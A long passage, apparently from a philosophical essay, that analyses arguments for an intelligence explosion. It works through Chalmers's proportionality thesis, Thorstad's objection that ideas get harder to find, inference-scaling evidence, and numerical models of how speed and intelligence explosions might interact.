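3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these slow timetables to make the premises easier to accept.

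A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as a ban on the research or a lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. A machine that tries its best and can't design anything better than itself is therefore a counterexample to the argument, not a defeater. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle, since AI+ systems might decide that building successors is not in their interest.

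### From human level to slightly above

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation. He argues that if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Because he measures intelligence by behavior, a simulation that behaves like a human counts as AI even if it isn't conscious. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

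The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still a copy of that brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or a training procedure a little.

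Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the argument only needs a method that can be extended far enough to take machines from about the human level to just above it. He expects those machines to then invent new methods.

### From slightly above to far above

The amplification premise contains Good's loop. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its designer, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues by induction that each system from AI₁ onward can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, and that enough of these steps lead to AI++.

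Good's own reasoning does not quite establish this. Let D(x) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can build. Good assumes that better designers build better systems, and that people can build something more intelligent than themselves. If people have intelligence x₀, they can build a machine of intelligence x₁ = D(x₀), which is greater than x₀. Because that machine is a better designer than people are, it can build one of intelligence x₂ = D(x₁), which is greater than x₁. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the gains may shrink so fast that intelligence never passes some limit, just as the numbers 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rise forever without reaching 2.

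Chalmers closes the gap in the argument with the proportionality thesis, the claim that a designer's ability to create intelligent systems always grows at least in proportion to its own intelligence. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent too. So if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain never shrinks from one machine to the next.

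The table compares this case with three others. Human intelligence is 1, and superintelligence begins at 100, a figure Chalmers uses as an example.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | 49 |
| 0.1 every time | 2.0 | 5.9 | 990 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.55 | about 6 × 10^19 |
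| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In the last row, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above the human level. The row above it begins with the same two gains, but its gains add up without limit, which is all that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* requires for its "boundlessness condition". Even so, the machines would need some sixty billion billion generations to reach 100, so growth can be unlimited and still be far too slow for an explosion.

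However, the case in the top row takes only 49 generations. Chalmers therefore only has to defend the proportionality thesis for one type of system over about a hundred generations, rather than for every possible mind indefinitely.

He gives two reasons to believe it. A 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, so the next gain might well exceed 10%. Even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers also considers whether machines might get stuck at a point where every small change makes them worse. He replies that there are a great many ways to alter a mind, and that a designer who sees a better design more than a small change away can build it directly.

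A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody that shows how much the argument depends on the proportionality thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis fails for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain limits improvement at some point. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different.

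### The problem of scale

The percentages in the table assume a numerical scale for intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. In the top row, if a human scores 10, the machines score a little over 1,000 after 49 generations. If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, the human scores 1 and the same machines score about 3. The gain per generation, which was a constant 10% on the first scale, falls from 4.1% at the start to 1.4% at the end on the second, and it would take 2,392 generations to reach a hundred times the human score.

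Chalmers accepts that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He would count only measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence, so that a machine scoring far above a human really is far more intelligent. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be centered on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would be important.

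This reply rules out absurd scales, but we may not be able to choose between a reasonable scale and its logarithm by intuition. Taking logarithms can make an explosion look gradual, but it doesn't change whether intelligence grows without limit. Ord points out that if a quantity grows past every finite value, so does its logarithm.

Whether a system's ability becomes infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a system goes longer and longer between mistakes until it makes none, its ability becomes infinite when measured by the average time between failures, but only reaches 100% when measured by the share of tasks it completes correctly. Ord adds that such a system might still lack important abilities, because the tasks might not test them.

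### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, using two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. His example of G is programming ability. H is an ability that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and large enough increases in G always bring increases in H. If we can create systems with more G than we have, both G and H will explode, absent defeaters.

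Let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x can create. Chalmers requires that G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever a has more G than b. This is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence. If the first new system has δ times as much G as we do, the nth has at least δⁿ times as much. The link between G and H can be looser, since for every level of H there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a superhuman level of H takes a thousand times our G, and each generation has 10% more G than the last, the 73rd generation reaches that level.

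Whether the link holds depends on the ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. But he notes that the designers don't need to have H themselves if they can create systems that do, so a brilliant but unhappy designer might still know how to build happy machines.

The choice of scale matters less for G than it did for intelligence, but only because the condition on G is easy to meet. For example, the machines in the last row of the table never get past 1.214. If we rescore each machine as 1 divided by its distance from that ceiling, the new score roughly doubles in every generation. It therefore meets Chalmers's condition for self-amplification, although the machines are barely improving. The condition on H rules this case out, because no score, however high, guarantees scientific ability far beyond ours. The argument therefore depends mostly on showing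 that H rises to superhuman levels, and the choice of scale for G doesn't help show that.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Under Chalmers's thesis, the gains either keep up or they don't. In 2013, Yudkowsky took the key issue to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are a matter of degree. A mind might reinvest its gains in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to draw its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

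He introduced the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If k had been 1.0006 with no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the process keeps growing, but its speed also depends heavily on the length of a generation.

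Suppose each unit of improvement in an AI leads to k further units in the next generation. If k is below 1, the gains shrink with each generation, but they can still add up to much more than the first. The total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, which is twice the first gain for k = 0.5 and a hundred times for k = 0.99.

Yudkowsky describes three positions in these terms:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** On many problems, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that invests w units of thought in itself might gain only log(w). With 1,000 units, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting that raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
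- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially, because people reinvest what they produce. AI raises the growth rate gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Gains in intelligence therefore did not become exponentially harder. Humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could.

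Yudkowsky takes the third position, though he calls this summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also limited because evolution did not become more intelligent as its products did. Its record is evidence about how hard each step was, not about how much better a smarter designer would be at the next one. Yudkowsky doesn't base his argument on the comparison with uranium, because an AI may look for a way around an obstacle, while a pile of uranium cannot remove the rods that slow its reaction.

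*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models research as a series of new ideas that arrive at random, each multiplying a system's capability A by some factor greater than 1. Ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε. If ε is positive, more capable systems find ideas faster, and A is virtually certain to become infinite at a finite date, which depends on chance. If ε is zero or negative, A never becomes infinite. However, the model assumes that the typical idea multiplies capability by as much late in the process as it did early on, which a critic of the proportionality thesis would dispute.

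### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the intelligence explosion itself, which, as he understands it, is exponential or hyperbolic growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because few things grow like that for long, he thinks the claim starts out improbable and needs strong evidence.

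Thorstad's most direct challenge to the proportionality thesis is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so artificial researchers would face the same decline. Even a mild decline becomes severe when it compounds over many generations. He adds that a single step that resists improvement can hold up the whole process, and that limited resources and physical laws will rule out some ways of improving.

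Thorstad also considers Chalmers's evidence far too thin. The one example, Turing, comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. The example also depends on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

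Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He calls the effort that goes into improving a system "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance":

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence I and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that the difficulty *falls* as 1/I. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit the equation

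dI/dt = (c + I) × I,

where c is the effort that people contribute. The clock starts when the machine contributes as much as they do, and people alone would have doubled its intelligence every 18 months.

Bostrom cites the historical record as evidence that the difficulty falls. If computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, then each doubling took no more work than the last, although it was twice as large. Thorstad responds that the effort was not constant and that intelligence did not double along with hardware. The chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

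Bostrom also lists ways improvement might be easy, such as training on more text or finding one decisive software insight. Thorstad finds some of these plausible, but sees no reason to think they would keep improvement easy for long enough.

### How strong is the objection?

Thorstad is right that the example of Turing isn't enough to establish the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. In 2012 he called the thesis the "key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it. McDermott had come close, by objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each system must exceed the last by at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether any real series of machines would satisfy the definitions.

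Parts of Thorstad's case are weaker against Chalmers than against Bostrom, because Chalmers needs neither hyperbolic nor indefinite growth. If each generation took a year, the 49 generations in the table would fit within his "decades". A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, asked why the growth has to be "sustained" when a few days of explosion might be enough. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. Both have a point, because the result depends on how many generations the process completes before it slows down, not on how long they take.

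Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reserves. For chess and Go, that result depends on the scale used. Programs have improved linearly in Elo rating, but as Ord explains, Elo is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the programs' odds of winning have grown exponentially. A linear trend is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. The exponential trend doesn't establish the proportionality thesis either, because neither Elo nor the odds of winning measure how good a program is at designing its successor.

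The objection that Chalmers argues from a single point on a curve also applies to arguments against an explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because high returns on one part of the curve can make up for low returns elsewhere. Falling returns in drug research or chip-making are evidence about the returns machines would get, but they don't settle the question.

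The best reply to the claim that ideas get harder to find comes from another commenter on *Summary*. Even if each doubling of intelligence takes more work than the last, progress can speed up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before but also doubles the machines' rate of research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. The commenter was answering one of Thorstad's blog posts and acknowledged that the paper avoids the mistake of overlooking this possibility. Someone still has to show that research capacity would grow that fast. The commenter suggested that falling costs could make this possible by increasing the number of artificial researchers as capable as the present ones.

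Chalmers had a similar fallback in 2012. He argued that even if machines can't think much better than the best humans, greater speed and numbers might take them nearly as far. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. But Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, so this fallback replaces Good's loop with faster and more numerous minds.

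## Can one explosion happen without the other?

Chalmers's claim that the two explosions are logically independent follows almost directly from his definitions, because he doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. It is harder to say whether one explosion would lead to the other in practice.

Suppose AI researchers need two years of their own time to produce each generation. A generation may double their speed, make them 10% more intelligent, do both or do neither. The table starts with human speed and intelligence, each set to 1.

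| Case | Calendar time for ten generations | Speed afterwards | Intelligence afterwards | When intelligence reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 years | 1 | 1 | never |
| Speed only | just under 4 years | 1,024 | 1 | never |
| Intelligence only | 20 years | 1 | 2.6 | year 98 |
| Both | just under 4 years | 1,024 | 2.6 | just before the end of year 4 |

The first row resembles most of the history of computing, in which machines improved while engineers stayed the same. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) describes another version, a virtual world that uses all its extra computing power to add more inhabitants. Each inhabitant has only as much computing power as before, so Hutter thinks its intelligence would stay bounded even if its program improved. The society might invent things faster, and might count as a single organism more intelligent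 than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. But he doubts that this would continue however large the society grew, and sees no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent as more individuals take part.

### Speed without intelligence

An example for the second row is uploads, which are software copies of human minds, running on ever faster computers. Vinge's example of the dog suggests that speed alone might not make such minds more intelligent. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through its thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge suspected that it would still not reach one human insight.

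The example shows that speed and intelligence are different, but it is less clear how much we can conclude from it about fast humans. A dog can't write anything down, so it would accumulate little knowledge in its thousand years, while a thousand years of human thought produced calculus and the transistor. To apply the example to the upload, we also have to assume that some ideas are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs.

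One reply is that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any calculation a computer can, so people could eventually work out anything a machine could. But a clerk who simulated a brilliant physicist's mind by hand could produce the physicist's papers without understanding them. The clerk would also need someone to supply the program first.

Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that improvements in the speed, size, number and design of minds scale differently. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but it can't do in four years what a human does in one. Nor can it do in 100 years what a human does in 95, even though it shares about 95% of our genes. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a scenario in which researchers only become faster "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem".

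The chimpanzee calculations are deliberately silly. They count against the assumption that a given amount of extra time is always equivalent to a given improvement in design, but they don't show that extra time is useless.

### Can speed buy intelligence?

A faster mind can search for longer before it has to answer. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, and that with unlimited computing power some would solve simple, well-defined problems perfectly. On messier problems, where the program has to learn, most level off below the best possible answer. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. It can think longer about each observation, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from only a few.

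Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can keep the model the same and let it think for longer. The models reason in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a model that ran ten times as fast could write ten times as many before a deadline. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven sets of difficult tasks, with budgets of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. Their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute, summarized the gains in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On a medical test, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

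Some of this improvement came from letting the models submit answers repeatedly. In one version of the experiment, a grader told them whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores on every set of tasks they tested this way. A researcher working on an unsolved problem often has no such grader.

AISI also measured how long a hacking task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For one recent model, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million extended this from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Twenty times as much thinking let it handle tasks about six times as long. But length mainly measures the amount of work, which we would expect to increase with extra time, and a long task may not require any idea that a short one doesn't.

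*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that charts can make such results look more impressive than they are. The horizontal axis is often logarithmic, so a straight line means that computing has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. This is a serious objection if someone has to pay for the computing. But in a speed explosion, computing does grow that fast. If every doubling of speed brought the same small gain in ability, infinitely many doublings would bring unlimited gains, all within the same four years. Diminishing returns of this kind would therefore not stop a speed explosion from causing an intelligence explosion, though a ceiling on ability would.

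There is some evidence of a ceiling on what extra thinking can achieve. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used, then flattened, and it flattened sooner on easier questions. However, the curve mostly compares different models rather than one model thinking for longer, and accuracy can't exceed 100% anyway. Stronger evidence is that 97% of the models used more computing on their wrong answers than on their right ones. This may be partly because hard questions take longer even when a model can solve them, but extra thinking clearly often failed to help.

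*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the dog, because it compares models that had different amounts of training. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed some 111,000 tokens. Those trained with a tenth as much computing needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (The essay puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match its own token counts.) More thinking could therefore make up for less training, but only until scores stopped rising with more tokens. On most tests, newer models kept improving up to higher token counts.

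These groups contain different models, so training may not explain the whole gap. Ruiloba Portilla also compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. The larger model scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller model gained more on another test. So for today's models, better design or training seems to increase the most that a model can achieve with extra time.

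A fast mind could also reach greater intelligence less directly, by doing research on minds. *Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's distinction between direct reach, the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do itself, and indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first creating another form. A speed superintelligence may lack the abilities of a better-designed mind and still be able to build one. Yudkowsky expected this to happen with uploads, because somebody would try to make them more intelligent and the altered uploads would take the changes further.

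This route matters more than longer search because it doesn't require the fast mind to think beyond its own ability. The comparison with the dog also fails here, because humans, unlike dogs, already do research on minds. Most of the time for such research would come after the explosion. Twenty doublings take only forty years as the researchers experience them. If speed then stayed at a million times the human level, they would experience another thousand years in the next nine hours. The outcome in the second row of the table is therefore stable only if these researchers never find a way to improve minds, find one but decide not to use it, or have to wait for experiments that they can't speed up.

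### Intelligence without speed

In the third row, each generation takes two calendar years no matter who designs it, perhaps because training the new system or building its hardware takes that long. With any fixed interval, intelligence eventually passes every level but is still finite on any given date.

Differences between animals give some support for separating the two explosions. As Hutter says, humans are more intelligent than dogs, not simply faster, and the same is true of dogs and worms. But he finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a virtual world with a fixed amount of computing power, even if its programs keep improving. If he is right, an intelligence explosion without a speed explosion needs a growing supply of hardware, though not faster hardware, since a larger mind can use more processors at the same speed.

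The rule that intelligence stays finite on every date has an exception, because smarter designers may also finish sooner. Vinge expected them to create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Suppose each generation of designers is 10% more intelligent than the last and gets 10% more done per year. The generations then take 2, 1.82, 1.65, 1.50 years and so on, which adds up to 22 years. Intelligence would pass every finite level within that time, even if no computer ever became faster, because the designers would need fewer steps of thought to reach each design.

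This result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If each generation gained a fixed 0.1 instead of 10%, the intervals would shrink to 1.82, 1.67 and 1.54 years, and their sum would grow without limit. Intelligence would grow by roughly 5% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. A fixed delay of even one day per generation, say to test the new system, would also prevent intelligence from becoming infinite in a finite time.

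### Both together

The last row is Chalmers's combined example. Without the doublings in speed, the same gains in intelligence would arrive every two years forever.

Speed grows much faster than intelligence, however. By the time intelligence reaches 100, after 49 generations, the machines are running about 560 trillion times as fast as at the start. The example doesn't need such an implausible speed. Suppose that speed stops rising after twenty doublings, at about a million times the human level, when intelligence is 6.7. Each later generation then takes one minute, and 29 more of them bring intelligence past 100 in about half an hour. A very fast intelligence explosion could therefore continue after a speed explosion ended early, although intelligence would not reach infinity by a fixed date.

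The loops can also succeed together where each would fail alone. Suppose that each generation takes twice as much work as the one before:

- If the researchers only double their speed, the extra work cancels the gain and every generation takes two years.
- If they only become 10% more intelligent, and get 10% more done, the first ten generations take more than nine centuries.
- If they do both, the intervals are again 2, 1.82, 1.65 and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 22 years.

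The two explosions may be logically independent but still depend on each other in practice. Evidence that hardware research gets harder too quickly for faster researchers to keep up would not by itself rule out a combined explosion of intelligence and speed.

### Who would notice?

Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change in an *observable* quantity within finite time, which raises the question of who could observe it. He distinguishes insiders, the software minds taking part in the process, from outsiders, the ordinary humans watching it.

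Suppose the insiders live in a virtual world, and faster computers speed up their minds and that world equally. They notice no change inside it, because their conversations, clocks and falling apples all keep the same pace relative to one another. If they can see out, they notice only that the outside world is slowing down. In a speed explosion that reached infinity, they would have an endless future while the universe outside slowed to a halt. Hutter compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole, where a traveler reaches the center in a finite time by his own clock but seems to a distant observer to take forever to cross the edge.

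Outsiders would see the virtual world speed up, but not for long. At first they could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Later their equipment would be too slow even to record, and they could measure only crude properties such as heat. Hutter adds that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The insiders might slow down to talk to humans, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Hutter concludes that perhaps neither group would experience an intelligence explosion. He asks whether one would then have happened, and compares this to the question about a tree that falls in a forest with no one around to hear it.

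Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice. Insiders could probably compare themselves with something that had not sped up, and they could recognize the difference that better algorithms made. He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process, but he expected it to affect the world around them.

Hutter's own account of the hardware supports Chalmers on the first point. The insiders design the computers, but robots in real factories have to build them. If a factory takes a month to make a chip, researchers running 1,024 times as fast as humans wait 85 years for it by their own clock. They would almost certainly notice the delay. The speed-up could go unnoticed only if the factories accelerated with everything else or someone else built the computers.

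The outsiders' fate depends on where the extra computing comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer. Outsiders could watch from a safe distance, and might eventually take it for an unusual physical process unrelated to intelligence. In an outward explosion, computers take over more and more matter without improving. Outsiders would have to compete for resources with more capable minds, and could flee only until the expansion became too fast to escape. Hutter thought computing was growing in both ways, with computers becoming faster and more numerous.

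The distinction between inward and outward explosions doesn't exactly match the one between speed and intelligence. An inward explosion could make minds faster, but it could also make them larger or more numerous. An outward explosion mainly adds throughput, so it could fill the galaxy with minds that think no faster than the first.

Outsiders could distinguish a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion by playing recordings of it in slow motion, for as long as they could still make recordings. If the insiders were human minds that had only become faster, people could follow a recording played slowly enough. Hutter considers a similar case, in which intelligence has an upper bound and humans are already close to it, though he thinks that unlikely. If the insiders had become far more intelligent, slowing the recording would do little to help people understand it.

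## Without physical limits, would a speed explosion go through?

If physics allowed computers to run at any speed, AI researchers running on their own chips would still have to find and build each improvement. The four-year series assumes that every doubling takes them the same two years of work and that nothing else delays them. Both assumptions could be false even without physical limits.

### If each doubling takes more work

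The effort factor, g, is the number by which the work needed for a doubling grows from one doubling to the next. If g is 1.5, the first doubling takes two years of work, the second three, and the third four and a half. Meanwhile, the researchers become twice as fast each time. Each doubling therefore takes g/2 times as much calendar time as the one before, and the intervals in years are

2, 2(g/2), 2(g/2)², 2(g/2)³, …

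If g is below 2, these add up to 2/(1 − g/2) years. If g is 2 or more, their sum grows without limit.

| Effort factor g | Years for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no finite value |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | no finite value |

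So research can keep getting harder forever without preventing a speed explosion. When g is 1.5, the eleventh doubling takes 58 times as much work as the first, but the researchers are by then 1,024 times as fast and finish it in about six weeks. When g is 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, which leaves exponential growth. When g is 3, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. Even then, the researchers gain a great deal from running on their own chips, since engineers who stayed at human speed would need 59,000 years for the first ten doublings.

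Just below the threshold, the explosion takes a long time to arrive, 40 years for g = 1.9 and 400 years for g = 1.99. If g is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, speed is certain to become infinite, and there is an even chance that this takes eight years or less. But there is also a 4% chance that it takes more than a century, and the average wait is infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that, when ideas arrive at random, the expected wait is also infinite if the feedback might be only just strong enough for an explosion, even though the explosion is certain.

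Economists usually describe the same obstacle with a number β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the model of AI software in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the level of technology raised to the power β is proportional to the total research done, if no effort is duplicated. Each doubling of technology then takes 2^β times as much research as the last, so g = 2^β, which is below 2 when β is below 1.

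### What the history of chips suggests

In 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians for figures on how many people it took to keep computers improving. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

This comparison gives a rough value for g. It runs from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 doublings at one every two years. Since the doublings kept roughly the same pace while the industry's research staff grew eighteenfold, the work for each doubling also grew about eighteenfold. That means the effort per doubling rose by a factor g of about 1.14 each time. With this value, the formula puts infinite speed at about 4.7 years, so the growing difficulty would delay the explosion by only eight months.

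This is because the 18-fold increase in researchers is small compared with the improvement in chips. For g to have been 2, the industry would have needed about three million times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad is right that even a mild decline in research productivity compounds. After a hundred doublings at the historical rate of decline, the next would take several hundred thousand times as much work as the first. But the researchers' speed also compounds, and by then they would be working about 10^30 times as fast.

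Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on this research, questions whether "harder" is the right word. By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times the original. The next doubling has to add that much again, so it isn't surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers, the figure used in the comment. Measured by the research needed for each extra transistor, progress became more than a million times easier. For a speed explosion, however, the doubling is the right unit, because the time a job takes depends on how many times faster the researchers have become. The comment's figures also give g = 1.14.

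The 4.7 years are an illustration, not a forecast, because the calculation assumes that the work per doubling keeps growing at its past rate indefinitely. It also assumes that doubling the density of chips doubles the speed of a mind that runs on them, but extra transistors may add throughput rather than serial speed. If a doubling of density made research s times as fast, the ratio between intervals would be g/s instead of g/2. The total would be 8.4 years for s = 1.5 and about 43 years for s = 1.2. For s = 1.1 there would be no explosion. If the work per doubling keeps growing at its past rate, an explosion requires each doubling of density to make research at least 15% faster, which is much less than the 100% the argument assumes.

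Finally, the calculation assumes that speeding up researchers has the same effect as hiring more of them. The chip industry hired 18 times as many people, while the AI team stays the same size and works 18 times as fast. The faster team may do better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that more researchers working at once are more likely to duplicate one another's work by accident. It also cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of this apparent waste is really a fall in average ability, because the most able people go into research first. A team that speeds up without growing avoids both problems. If useful output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the real difficulty of a doubling rose about fourfold between 1971 and 2014, not eighteenfold. That would lower g to 1.07 and the total to 4.3 years.

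On the other hand, new people bring new ideas. This came up in the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a reply to Thorstad that the poster wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought. The poster imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same training and background, but they could retrain and think of new things, whereas a firm that keeps hiring has to accept less able people. A commenter agreed that a few copies would be useful but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", where everyone shared her blind spots. The commenter argued that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

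The objection was about copies, but it applies equally to a team that speeds up without gaining new members. Nobody in the discussion estimated how much the lack of variety would slow progress. To prevent the explosion at the industry's g, it would have to cancel about six-sevenths of the benefit of each doubling in speed.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Now suppose research doesn't get harder, so g is 1, but building and testing each new generation of computers takes three months, however fast the researchers think.

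| Generation | Time to design | Time to build and test | Finished at | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 3 months | year 2.25 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 months | year 3.5 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 months | year 4.25 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 months | year 4.75 | 16 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 3 months | year 6.5 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 3 months | year 9 | about 1 million |

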